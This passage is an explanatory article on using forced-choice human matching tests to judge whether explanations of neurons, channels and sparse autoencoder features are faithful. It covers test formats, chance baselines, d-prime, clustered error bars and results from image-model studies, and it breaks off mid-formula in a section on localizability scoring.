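# Forced-choice human matching tests as evidence that explanations of model internals are faithful

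## What is a matching test, and what would make an explanation faithful?

A matching test is used to check explanations of what happens inside a neural network. A human rater sees an explanation of one small part of the network and picks the example that belongs with it from a fixed set of options. In some versions, the rater sees an example and picks the explanation. Researchers often present a high number of correct picks as evidence that the explanation is faithful, meaning that it accurately describes what that part of the network responds to or does.

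In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed raters nine photographs that strongly activate one part of an image-recognition network on one side of the screen, and nine that activate it least on the other. In the middle are two new photographs, and the rater has to choose the one that also strongly activates that part. If the nine strongly activating photographs all showed striped things, and one of the new photographs showed a zebra, the choice would be easy. Often there is no such obvious common feature, and Borowski and colleagues admit that correct answers frequently surprised them. The rater clicks a number from 1 to 3 beside the chosen photograph to record confidence, and then learns which answer was right. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve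 Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, later used the same task on nine networks, and deliberately gave no hint about whether to look at colours or shapes.

The eighteen photographs at the sides are the reference examples, which here make up the whole explanation. The two in the middle are the query examples, and the wrong one is called the foil.

### Units, activations and features

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers from the previous one. A unit is any internal part of the network whose activity someone wants to explain, and its activation is the number it produces for a given input. "Activation" can also mean the whole list of numbers that a layer produces. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) define a unit as any function that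 takes the network's input and returns a single number. The simplest unit is a neuron, which is one entry in a layer's list. In image networks, researchers more often study a channel, which applies the same small pattern detector at every position in the picture. This produces a map of numbers, which can be averaged into a single number.

Many single neurons respond strongly to several unrelated things, which makes them awkward units of analysis. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes how this problem, called polysemanticity, led researchers to shift from neurons to features. A feature is a direction in a layer's activity, roughly a weighted combination of many neurons, that researchers treat as one unit of meaning.

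The usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder, a small separate network. It takes a layer's list of activations, h, and computes from it a much longer list, z, in which nearly every entry is zero. Then it rebuilds the original as a weighted sum:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

Each d is a direction, or feature, and each z is that feature's activation on the current input. In the standard version, training minimizes the sum of two penalties. The first is the squared distance between h and its reconstruction. The second is λ(|z₁| + … + |zₙ|), which discourages the autoencoder from using many features at once, and the constant λ sets the weight of this penalty. A single dictionary can contain tens of thousands of features. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) lists well-known examples that researchers reported in 2024, including features for the Golden Gate Bridge,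 errors in computer code and sycophantic praise.

Training the autoencoder yields a direction and a column of numbers, but not those names. Somebody still has to work out what the direction stands for, if it stands for anything a person would recognise.

### Three kinds of explanation

In this literature, an explanation is anything a researcher uses to show what a unit does. The easiest kind to produce is a set of top-activating examples. The researcher runs many inputs through the network, sorts them by the unit's activation and shows the top few, sometimes with a few from the bottom for contrast.

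The second kind is a synthetic image. A program repeatedly adjusts the pixels of a picture in whatever direction raises the unit's activation. Left alone, this process tends to produce noisy patterns, so researchers add constraints and tricks, such as randomly shifting and rotating the picture along the way. The results can be striking. Borowski and colleagues remark that they owe as much to art and engineering as to science, and ask whether such a picture still shows what the unit is selective for. (Their raters did better with ordinary photographs.)

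An explanation of a language model feature is usually a short description, such as "mentions of tourism". There are tens of thousands of features, so nobody writes these descriptions by hand. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, describe the standard procedure, which is to collect texts on which the feature is active and ask a language model to summarize them. The resulting description depends on whether the researcher chooses the texts with the strongest activations or samples from several levels of activation. Paulo and Belrose also question the assumption that an understandable feature must have a meaning that can be put briefly into words. A person might come to understand a feature from examples without being able to name it.

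### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two properties that other researchers had often conflated. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. They were writing about explanations of a model's decisions, but the distinction also applies to single units, where a faithful explanation correctly describes what the unit responds to or does.

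Either property can occur without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a component trained on human-written reasons to produce reasons for a model's decisions. Its output will probably read well, but nothing ties it to the model's computation. They worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false explanation of where the prediction came from. In 2026, Barez and colleagues still list among the field's problems that researchers often show people can understand a method's output, but pay less attention to whether the output is true of the model.

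Jacovi and Goldberg go further and hold that human judgement of explanations has no place in a test of faithfulness, since people who could check an explanation against the model would not need the explanation. This objection doesn't quite rule out matching tests, because the rater makes a prediction instead of judging whether the explanation is good, and the prediction is checked against the recorded activation. Jacovi and Goldberg themselves mention this kind of exercise as a way of turning an explanation into decisions that can be compared with the model's.

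They are also wary of relying on task performance, and give an invented example of a tool that highlights the words supposedly behind a model's answer. The tool highlights random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users trust the model more when the highlights look sensible, so they do better with the tool than without it, even though every highlight is false by design. A good matching score could likewise come from something helpful in the explanations other than their truth.

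Their last point is that faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation simplifies and so loses information, and for almost any explanation somebody can find an input where it fails. It is therefore more useful to know how faithful an explanation is, and on which inputs, than whether it is perfectly faithful.

### Three claims inside "faithful"

Calling an explanation of a unit "faithful" can mean at least three different things, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the others.

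The weakest claim is that the explanation fits the unit's strongest inputs. A stronger one is that it fits all the inputs, including the many on which the unit does little or nothing. Oikarinen and colleagues show the difference with a toy example of six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A "pets" neuron is active on the first three and inactive on the rest. Four candidate explanations score as follows.

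| Explanation | Share of the active pictures that it covers | Share of the pictures it covers that are active | Overlap (pictures in both groups ÷ pictures in either) |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Judged only on the active pictures (the first column of scores), "animal" seems as good as "pet". The mistake in "animal" appears only on the bear, the monkey and the flamingo. A rater given "animal" would also answer a matching question correctly whenever the foil showed a car.

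A test of the second claim, called a predictive test here, therefore needs a broad sample of inputs. In a typical example from *NeuronScope* (2026), a simulator receives the explanation and predicts the neuron's activation on inputs that were not used to write the explanation. The score is the correlation between predicted and true activations. *NeuronScope* calls this score faithfulness, which is a reasonable use of the word, but the score covers only what activates the neuron.

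The third claim is about the unit's effect on the model's output. Checking it requires an interventional test, in which the researcher changes the input or the unit and compares the result with what the explanation implies. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) similarly separates inputs from outputs when scoring the faithfulness of a description. One score measures how well the description captures the inputs that trigger a feature. For the other, the researchers fix the feature's activation at a high value, let the model write, and check whether the description fits the resulting text better than it fits text produced by amplifying a different feature.

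The inputs that trigger a feature often differ in meaning from its effect on the output. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied features of Gemma 2, a small open language model, and found 215 with well-supported descriptions of both. In 70.7% of these, the two descriptions differed in meaning. One feature responds to tourism, and amplifying it makes the model favour particular destinations such as Malibu, Kauai and Puglia. Another responds to the word "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry", and no one could establish a connection between the two.

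The exact percentage deserves some caution because a language model helped sort the cases, though the researchers reviewed its work, and because most of the mismatches are between related ideas. One mismatched feature responds to trucks and promotes words like "freight" and "loading", which a more lenient judge might have called the same topic. Even so, a rater can correctly pick out the text about tourism without learning anything about the feature's connection to Malibu.

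The opening question with the photographs bears on the first claim. Both of its query examples come from the extremes of the unit's range. Borowski and colleagues chose them that way because they wanted to know the best performance people could reach.

### The formats

Most matching tests, like that question, give the rater an explanation and ask which example fits it. In the text version in *SAEExplainer* (2026), raters read a sentence describing a feature and then two texts, A and B. One text strongly activates the feature, while the other, the foil, has a similar meaning but an activation of exactly zero.

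In the reverse format, the rater starts from an example and chooses among explanations. *Interpretable Models for Understanding Immersive Simulations* (2019) studies models that divide a recording of a simulation into periods. In its test, the rater sees a piece of data and picks which of two plausible explanations belongs to it. The foil is now a wrong explanation, which changes what the rater needs to know, because the rater can choose an explanation only because it is less wrong than the other.

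The remaining format is picking the odd one out, without a separate explanation. Paulo and Belrose show five short texts. Four activate a given feature to a similar degree, and the fifth is an intruder that activates other features but not this one. They highlight the active words in the four and random words in the intruder, so that the highlighting alone doesn't reveal the answer. Random choice finds the intruder 20% of the time. The format descends from a 2009 test by Chang and colleagues, who asked people to spot the word that did not belong in a list produced by a topic model (a program that sorts words into themes). Success shows that a unit's examples have something in common that people can see, but not that a given sentence describes it correctly.

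### Where the idea came from

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, complained that the field judged interpretability largely by "you'll know it when you see it". They sorted the alternatives by who does the testing and on what. Application-grounded evaluation tests real users on the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses. Human-grounded evaluation also tests people, but on a simplified task. Functionally grounded evaluation uses no people and measures a proxy for interpretability, such as how few parts a model has.

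Matching tests are human-grounded evaluations. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested three experiments of this kind. In binary forced choice, people see two explanations and choose the better one. In forward simulation, they see an explanation and an input and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they see an explanation, an input and an output, and work out what would have to change to get a different output.

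Papers use these names inconsistently. In the 2017 sense, binary forced choice means that raters pick the explanation they think is better, and there is no right answer. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) keeps that meaning, but the 2019 simulation paper uses the same name for choosing the explanation that fits a piece of data. Matching tests that have a right answer are closer to forward simulation. Doshi-Velez and Kim classify the odd-one-out test as forward simulation, and Borowski and colleagues describe their task as forward simulation with two options. In what follows, "forced choice" means only that the rater must pick one of a fixed number of options and cannot abstain.

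The best reason to run a matching test, rather than ask people whether an explanation makes sense to them, is that their answers may not track anything useful. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, measured simulatability, which is how well a person given an explanation can predict what the model will do. They also had people rate from 1 to 7 whether each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". The ratings did not predict who would get the answers right. For text, moving from a rating of 4 to a rating of 5 went with a change in accuracy somewhere between a loss of 2.9 percentage points and a gain of 5.2. The study had only 32 participants, and Hase and Bansal note that they have not shown that there is no link. Opinions also vary widely between people. When Borowski and colleagues asked how intuitive synthetic images seemed, the average rating was neutral,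 with individual ratings spread widely on both sides.

Raters must also answer every question. If they could skip the ones that an explanation doesn't help with, a very narrow explanation would score very well on the few that remained. Hase and Bansal required a prediction on every input for this reason. Raters who have no idea then have to guess, and with two options they will be right about half the time. This guess rate is one divided by the number of options. Raters may also beat the guess rate without the explanation's help, so a careful study adds a control condition, in which people answer the same questions with no explanation or a simpler one. Barez and colleagues define the usefulness of an explanation as accuracy with it minus accuracy without it.

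## What score shows more than guessing?

Suppose a rater reads an explanation of one unit, answers 20 four-option questions about it, and gets 10 right. Someone guessing at random would get 5 right on average, but with only 20 questions, a guesser might sometimes get 10 by luck.

### Luck on one set of questions

With k options, the guess rate is g = 1/k. If a rater guesses every time, and each guess is independent of the others, the probability of exactly c correct answers out of n is

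P(c) = C(n, c) × gᶜ × (1 − g)ⁿ⁻ᶜ

where C(n, c) is the number of ways to choose which c of the n questions come out right. For 10 correct out of 20 with four options, this is about 0.010. The binomial test adds up the probabilities of every result at least this good, from 10 correct to 20, and the total is about 0.014. So roughly one guesser in 70 would do as well as this rater.

Researchers usually count a probability below 0.05 as evidence against guessing, so 10 correct is enough. Eight is not, since about one guesser in ten would get at least 8. If the questions had only two options, guessers would average 10 out of 20, and the rater would need 15.

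When a test has many questions, even a fairly low score can be significantly better than guessing. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) ran an odd-one-out test with five options on features of Boltz-1, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins. Their judge was a language model rather than a person, but the arithmetic is the same. The typical feature had 42 questions, so 14 correct answers, a third of the total, were enough for a p-value below 0.05. By this binomial test, the judge beat guessing on 61 of 141 features. Jedryszek and Crook used a stricter threshold for their results, at least half the answers correct, and the judge met it on only 17 features.

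Using 1/k as the guess rate also assumes that nothing in the question's layout gives away the answer. In the protein test, each example is a stretch of 33 amino acids centred where a feature is most active, with the active amino acids highlighted. The intruder needs highlighting too, though the feature is usually inactive there. If the right number of amino acids are highlighted in random places, a rule that ignores the protein and picks the example with no highlighting at its centre finds the intruder 80% of the time, so 20% would be the wrong baseline. Jedryszek and Crook instead copied the highlighting from another real example of the feature, and the success rate of a rule that used only highlight positions fell to 20.4%.

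Jedryszek and Crook adapted their odd-one-out test from Paulo and Belrose, who matched only the number of highlighted words and chose their positions at random. How much these random positions reveal the answer in ordinary text depends on where the active words tend to fall in each excerpt.

### Matching a whole list at once

A researcher can also give the rater n explanations and n units, each unit represented by some examples, and ask for a complete one-to-one pairing. A rater who guesses has a 1/n chance of pairing any given explanation with its own unit, so the expected number of correct pairs is n × 1/n = 1, whatever the value of n. The pairings are not independent, because each unit can be used only once, but this doesn't affect the average.

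Percentages are misleading here because guessing produces one correct pair on average, which is 25% of a list of four but 2% of a list of fifty. For lists of six or more, a guesser gets at least three pairs right about 8% of the time and at least four about 2% of the time, almost regardless of length. Four correct pairs out of a hundred would therefore be fairly good evidence that the rater wasn't just guessing, even though 4% is a very low score.

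The rater can also work by elimination. Someone who is certain of eight pairs out of ten and guesses the last two will get nine right on average, so the easy units raise the score on the hard ones. The binomial test assumes that each answer is independent of the others, so it is the wrong test for these results.

### Comparing scores from different formats

Raw scores from tests with different numbers of options are hard to compare. Borowski and colleagues report 82% for synthetic images and 92% for photographs, with two options. Paulo and Belrose, who acted as their own raters, got 64% with five. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, report a score of 40% with four options, on a task where people used explanations to find the correct one among four predictions by an image classifier. (That task is about a model's decisions, not single units, but the scoring problem is the same.)

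The usual correction imagines that the rater knows the answer to a share s of the questions and guesses the rest. The expected score p is then

p = s + (1 − s)g

and solving for s gives the guess-corrected score:

s = (p − g)/(1 − g)

The chance-corrected score is 0 for guessing and 1 when every answer is right. With two options, 82% correct gives (0.82 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.64. The table also gives d′ ("d-prime"), another measure of how well raters tell the right option from the wrong ones.

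| Result | Options | Raw score | Guess-corrected score | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic images | 2 | 82% | 0.64 | 1.29 |
| Photographs | 2 | 92% | 0.84 | 1.99 |
| Odd one out among texts | 5 | 64% | 0.55 | 1.46 |
| Correct prediction among four | 4 | 40% | 0.20 | 0.52 |

The guess correction assumes that a rater either knows the answer or guesses at random from all the options, which is often wrong. A rater who can always rule out two of four options, but can't choose between the other two, will score 50%. The corrected score is 0.33, although this rater never knew the answer.

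The measure d′ comes from signal detection theory, which studies how well people tell a signal from noise. The theory assumes that each option gives the rater some sense of how well it fits, and that this sense varies from question to question. This sense of fit is assumed to follow one normal curve for right options and another, with the same spread, for foils, and d′ is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. The rater picks whichever option seems to fit better. *A Generalized ideal observer model for decoding sensory neural responses* points out that a rater comparing two things needs no fixed threshold for what counts as a good fit.

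The difference between the two impressions has an average of d′ and a standard deviation of √2. The rater is right whenever this difference is positive, and working backwards from the share of correct answers gives

d′ = √2 · z(p)

where z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share p of the curve below it. For 82%, z is about 0.92, so d′ is 1.29.

The formula also assumes that raters have no preference for a position on the screen. Jedryszek and Crook's judge found the intruder 28% of the time when it came first in the list and 40% when it came last. Random ordering keeps such a preference from favouring particular features, but the preference still reduces the number of correct answers, so the formula underestimates d′.

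With more than two options there is no such simple formula, so the values in the table come from numerical integration under the same assumptions. The guess correction ranks the odd-one-out result below the synthetic-image result, while d′ ranks it above. This is because extra foils only make lucky guesses rarer under the guess correction, whereas under d′ each one also adds a chance for a wrong option to look right by accident, so a correct choice against four foils counts for more. Which result is better therefore depends on a theory of how raters choose, and neither measure adjusts for one study having easier foils than another.

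### Why 2,520 answers can be worth 260

The binomial test assumes that every answer is independent evidence, which is rarely true in a large study. Zimmermann and colleagues tested 84 units in each network with 30 raters per unit, which makes 2,520 answers per network for each type of explanation. But if a unit responds to something obvious, like dogs, nearly all 30 raters will get it right. Their answers mostly show that this one unit is easy, so the thirtieth correct answer adds very little to the first 29.

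Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people from one household. Their solution is the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, credits to Leslie Kish:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of answers per unit, and ρ is the correlation between two answers about the same unit. If ρ is 0, answers about one unit are no more alike than answers about different units. If ρ is 1, all raters give the same result for a unit, so 30 answers give no more information than one.

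If ρ is 0.3, for example, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.3 = 9.7, and the effective sample size is 2,520/9.7, or about 260. For a score of 80%, the 95% margin of error grows from 1.6 to 4.9 percentage points.

The true ρ may well be lower. In a small pilot study, Zimmermann and colleagues found that the standard deviation of scores between units was 0.15. At an average score of 80%, that would make ρ about 0.14 and the effective number of answers about 500, which is still a fifth of the raw count.

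Adding raters doesn't help much, so a researcher with money left over should test more units instead. If ρ is 0.3, answers from ten raters per unit are equivalent to about 227 independent answers, and no number of raters could raise that above 84/0.3 = 280.

The effect of the correction varies across language model benchmarks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) compared standard errors with and without an adjustment for questions that belong together. The adjustment made the standard error about three times as large on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, but only 10% larger on RACE-H, another reading test.

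There are two common ways to make the adjustment. Zimmermann and colleagues averaged the answers for each unit and computed error bars from those averages. The software library *evalci* (2026) repeatedly draws whole groups of answers at random, with replacement, and measures how much the score varies between draws. Both methods need a reasonable number of groups, and *GYROval* gives about 50 as the usual minimum. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that standard normal-curve intervals are unreliable with fewer than a few hundred data points, including when questions are grouped.

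What a margin of error shows also depends on what the researcher averages over. Borowski and colleagues report 82 ± 4% for synthetic images, with the margin computed from the averages of ten participants. This margin shows how much the score might change with different people, but not how much it might change with different units. Variation across units matters more for generalising to the whole network.

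### Careless raters

Crowd workers who click at random earn as much as those who think about their answers, unless someone notices. Random clicking pulls the score towards the guess rate. For example, if careful raters would score 90% on two-option questions and a fifth of the raters click at random, the overall score will be 82%.

Zimmermann and colleagues mixed five obvious questions into each set of 40 real ones and dropped anyone who got fewer than four of the five right. Because each question had only two options, someone guessing would still pass this check 19% of the time. They therefore also dropped people who read the instructions for less than 15 seconds, finished the whole task in under 135 seconds or took more than 2,500, or chose the same screen position more than 90% of the time. After all exclusions, 76,000 of the 133,310 answers remained. The excluded answers included 10,570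 that were removed only because a technical fault had let people take part more than once.

Rules for excluding inattentive raters are safe as long as they don't depend on answers to the real questions. Suppose 100 people guess on 40 two-option questions, and the researcher keeps the better-scoring half, assuming the others weren't trying. The remaining 50 will average about 56% correct despite only guessing. Even with good rules, the final score describes attentive raters, who may be better at the task than people in general.

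### Luck across many tests

At a threshold of 0.05, one guesser in twenty passes by chance, so a researcher who runs many tests should expect some false positives. If Jedryszek and Crook's judge had guessed on all 141 features, up to about seven features would still have passed the binomial test.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a famous case of this problem. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis tested a great many spots in the salmon's brain without correcting for the number of tests, and it found some whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures.

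Zimmermann and colleagues compared nine networks with each other, which takes 36 tests. Even if the networks were all equally easy to interpret, about two of these tests would be expected to give a p-value below 0.05. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.0014. Zimmermann and colleagues used Holm's method, which is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/36, the next smallest with 0.05/35, and so on, and stops at the first one that isn't significant. After this correction, most of the differences between networks were not significant when the explanations were photographs.

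The correction has to account for every comparison the researcher ran. *evalci* adjusts across all pairs of models, so a researcher can't run 36 tests, report the best three and correct for only three.

### From a passing score to a faithful explanation

A score too high to be luck could still have causes other than a faithful explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes an experiment in which simple classifiers were trained to read the sentiment of film reviews from the layers of BERT, an older language model. The classifiers beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but at no layer were they detectably better than classifiers trained on copies of BERT that had random weights and had learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap et al., 2026) reports a similar problem with automated scores for sparse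 autoencoder features and recommends random networks as a routine baseline.

A random network is a useful comparison, but a high score there doesn't mean the explanations are unfaithful. One of its units might respond to a particular word, for example, and an explanation that names the word would be faithful. The high score just wouldn't be evidence that the network had learned anything.

For faithfulness itself, the relevant comparison is with false explanations. The probability of 0.014 at the start of this section is the chance that a guesser gets at least 10 out of 20. It is easy to mistake for the chance that an explanation with this score is false, which also depends on how many explanations are false to begin with and how often raters do well with them. Bayes' rule combines these:

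P(faithful | pass) = P(pass | faithful) × P(faithful) ÷ P(pass)

Suppose a method produces 1,000 explanations, of which 300 are faithful, and 90% of the faithful ones pass the test. That makes 270 passes. If 60% of the 700 unfaithful explanations also pass, they add another 420, so a pass raises the probability that an explanation is faithful only from 30% to 39% (270 of 690). If only 10% of the unfaithful ones pass, they add 70, and 79% of the explanations that pass are faithful.

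The test's usefulness depends mostly on how often false explanations pass. If all 300 faithful explanations passed instead of 270, the share of passing explanations that are faithful would rise only from 39% to 42%.

A vague explanation can easily reach a rate of 60%. Suppose the "pets" neuron from the previous section is falsely explained as "animal", and two of the four options in every question show no animal. The rater rules those out, guesses between the other two and is right half the time. Such a rater gets at least 10 out of 20 in 59% of attempts, compared with 1.4% for someone who guesses among all four.

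Participants in Kim and colleagues' study were convinced by 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions. An explanation can correctly show how a model made a mistake, so this isn't the rate at which people accept false explanations. But it gives little reason to assume that people will instinctively reject a bad explanation.

A researcher can estimate how often false explanations pass by mixing some with the real ones. The easiest way is to swap explanations between units at random, but a rater who reads "musical instruments" beside a neuron for pets will probably do no better than guessing. The estimate will then be too low, because explanation methods often make mistakes that are closer to the truth, such as labeling that neuron "animal".

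## How well do people match explanations to units in image models?

In two-option tests on image networks, people shown real photographs as the explanation usually answer correctly about 80 to 90% of the time. They do worse with synthetic images and score close to 50% with no explanation. These figures come from a few studies, most of which reuse the task Borowski and colleagues designed.

### Photographs against synthetic images

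Borowski and colleagues ran their experiments in a darkened room, with each participant's chin on a rest 60 cm from the screen. They studied channels in Inception V1 (also called GoogLeNet), an older image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each channel, they ranked 50,000 ImageNet photographs from strongest to weakest activation. The right answer to each question was a photograph ranked between 91st and 110th, and the wrong answer was one of the bottom 20.

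In the first experiment, ten people who already knew about this kind of network answered questions on 45 channels from nine layers, with photographs as references, with synthetic images as references, and with no references. After some practice, they also got attention checks, in which one query photograph was a copy of a reference image, and they missed 2 of 180.

In this experiment, participants scored 82% when the reference images were synthetic and 92% when they were photographs. Without references they were near chance, so they couldn't reliably find the answer from the query photographs alone. They were also more confident with reference photographs and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster.

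This surprised Borowski and colleagues, who had included the photographs only as a simple baseline. A synthetic image is supposed to show what a channel responds to without the clutter of a real scene. One could object that the photographs had an unfair advantage because the query images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a unit behaves on natural images. That is reasonable, but it means the test measures how useful the synthetic images are for that purpose. The synthetic images could still accurately show how a channel behaves on other kinds of images, and they activated the channels about ten times as strongly as the photographs did.

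The second experiment varied the number of reference images, with 23 participants, 13 of them lay people, and 80 channels. Participants scored 73% with a single strongly activating photograph and 91% with nine photographs from each end of the activation range. The same increase in references raised scores less for synthetic images, from 64% to 72%.

That 72% is ten points below the 82% from the first experiment, although the images were arranged the same way. The score for photographs hardly changed. The second experiment used different people and a different selection of channels, and each person answered only 20 questions per arrangement. So the advantage of photographs is well supported, but the 82% figure is only a rough estimate.

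Borowski and colleagues expected experts to do better than lay people, who were told only that a "computer program" had "favorite images". They found no significant difference. The groups were small enough that the study could have missed a modest difference, but people evidently don't need to know anything about neural networks to do the task.

Some channels were much easier than others. All ten participants in the first experiment answered correctly on channels that separated dogs from humans or round things from angular ones. On one of the hardest channels, four were right with synthetic images and nine with photographs. On another, more were right with synthetic images than with photographs. The samples are tiny, but these results suggest that a low score can come from a poor explanation as well as from a confusing unit.

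### Nine networks of different sizes

Zimmermann and colleagues used the same task to test whether larger and more accurate networks are easier to understand. They had some reason to think so. A larger network has more units, so a single unit might not have to respond to several unrelated things. Networks trained on more data also tend to make decisions more like people's.

The nine networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters (the numbers a network learns in training), to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Zimmermann and colleagues compared two versions each of ResNet-50 and ViT-B, one trained on about a million ImageNet photographs and the other on 400 million images from the web. They also included a ResNet-50 trained to resist tiny image changes meant to fool it. They picked random layers in each network, then random units within those layers.

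Zimmermann and colleagues accepted only crowd workers from six English-speaking countries who had completed at least 2,000 earlier tasks with a 99% approval rate. Each worker had to solve at least five practice questions before starting the 40 real ones, and got feedback throughout. They kept recruiting until 63 people per network had passed the checks described in the previous section. Altogether, more than 1,900 people answered questions about 767 units.

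With photographs, people chose correctly about 80% of the time for every network. They did slightly worse on the newest designs, ConvNeXt and ViT, than on GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. The networks' accuracy at classifying images ranged from about 60% to 85%, but the more accurate ones were no easier to interpret. Zimmermann and colleagues had set 10 percentage points as the smallest difference between networks that would matter in practice, and they found none that large.

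Photographs also worked better than synthetic images in every network tested with both. The researchers didn't test synthetic images on the ViT networks, because the only method that produced intelligible pictures relied on a step they couldn't justify.

The result covers only a 13-fold range of model sizes. Other researchers had already built a 22-billion-parameter vision model, but its weights were not public. Zimmermann and colleagues think testing larger models would be unlikely to change the result much. That is plausible given how little scores varied with size, but it is still an extrapolation. The 80% score also applies only to query photographs from the extremes of a unit's activation range, and scores drop sharply with less extreme ones.

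How well people matched explanations to units varied much more between units in a single network than between networks. To find out why, Zimmermann and colleagues checked whether people did better on units whose activation was concentrated in one part of the image, or on units that were rarely active, but neither property explained the differences. They published all the participants' answers, partly so that others could use them to build automated raters.

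### Neurons against dictionary features

If a neuron responds to both dogs and cars, the photographs that activate it most will include both, and a rater may struggle to see what they have in common. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) tested whether people do better with directions that combine many neurons.

They started with a neuron and the 300 photographs that activated it most. Then they recorded the activity of the neuron's whole layer on those photographs in a large table A, with one row per photograph, and approximated it as a product of two smaller tables:

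A ≈ ZDᵀ

The ten columns of D are directions in the layer's activity, and Z gives the amount of each direction in each photograph. The method is called non-negative matrix factorization because no entry in either table can be negative. It serves roughly the same purpose as a sparse autoencoder.

For each neuron, Colin and colleagues kept the one direction out of ten that was most often the strongest across the 300 photographs. This section calls that direction the neuron's dictionary feature. They ranked a larger set of photographs by their activation along this direction and made matching questions from the ranking. They estimated that the dictionary features affected the network's decisions at least as much as the neurons did.

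Of the 481 people recruited for three experiments, 392 passed the checks. Each participant answered 40 questions about either neurons or dictionary features.

| Experiment | Network | Neurons | Dictionary features |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: original task | ResNet50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| II: matched categories | ResNet50 | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| III: matched categories | VGG16 | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Dictionary features won each time, by between 4 and 9 points, and the advantage grew in deeper layers.

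Experiment II addressed a weakness in the original task. If a neuron responds to fish scales, the photographs that activate it most will show fish, and those that activate it least might show dogs. A rater can then choose the fish over the dog without noticing the scales. To make this harder, Colin and colleagues looked for weakly activating reference photographs from the same ImageNet categories as the strongly activating ones. When they found none, they moved to a broader category, for up to four rounds.

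After this change, dictionary features' lead grew from 4.7 to 8.9 points. It should have shrunk if they had won only because raters could sort their photographs by category. But Colin and colleagues looked through the questions and judged that the fix had only partly worked, so some of the remaining score may still come from recognising categories.

The results also make it harder to compare networks. ResNet50 and VGG16 scored about the same when people judged neurons, but ResNet50 scored 3.6 points higher when they judged dictionary features. Colin and colleagues found that ResNet50's dictionary features were spread over more neurons, so tests of single neurons may have understated how interpretable the network is. The same could be true of some of the nine networks that Zimmermann and colleagues compared.

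Colin and colleagues fitted each dictionary to the photographs that most strongly activated one neuron. This made the comparison with that neuron fair, but researchers normally fit a dictionary to a whole layer, using a broad range of images. Colin and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether features from such a dictionary would do as well.

### Why some researchers moved away from two options

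Few human tests cover sparse autoencoder features in image models. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that researchers very often evaluate these autoencoders only by how accurately they reconstruct activations or how few features they use. They also found that the standard measures don't correlate with one another.

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested people on such features, but first they argued against using the two-option task to compare networks. They took questions about two of the networks from the nine-network study and replaced the strongly activating reference photographs with ones from the middle of the ranking (about 25,000th out of 50,000), which should give almost no information about what the unit responds to. They kept the weakly activating references.

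People still scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on ViT-B, both significantly above 50%. They presumably worked by elimination. If the weakly activating photographs all show corn, the query photograph with corn is probably the foil, even if the rater doesn't know what the unit responds to.

In the original study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B 80%. Colin and colleagues subtract the new baselines and conclude that the order reverses, since ViT-B is now further above its baseline. The order doesn't reverse if the baselines go into the guess correction from the previous section instead, which gives a tie, with 0.58 for ResNet-50 and 0.57 for ViT-B. The original three-point difference is weak evidence anyway, because ResNet-50's score fell from 83% to 78.8% when Colin's group repeated the test on nearly the same neurons for the dictionary study.

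The control shows that part of a two-option score can come from knowing what a unit doesn't respond to, and that this part can differ between networks.

### Pointing at a feature and describing it

The replacement has two tasks, neither of them multiple-choice. In both, the participant sees a synthetic image and nine photographs that strongly activate the feature, each with a heat map showing where the feature is active.

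In the localizability task, the participant then sees a new photograph and clicks where they think the feature will be active. Colin and colleagues compare the click with a heat map for that photograph. Let p be the share of the heat map with values no higher than the value at the click, and let m be the share with values no higher than the map's average. The score is

s = 0.5 × p/m, if the click is below the average

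s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m)/(1 − m), otherwise

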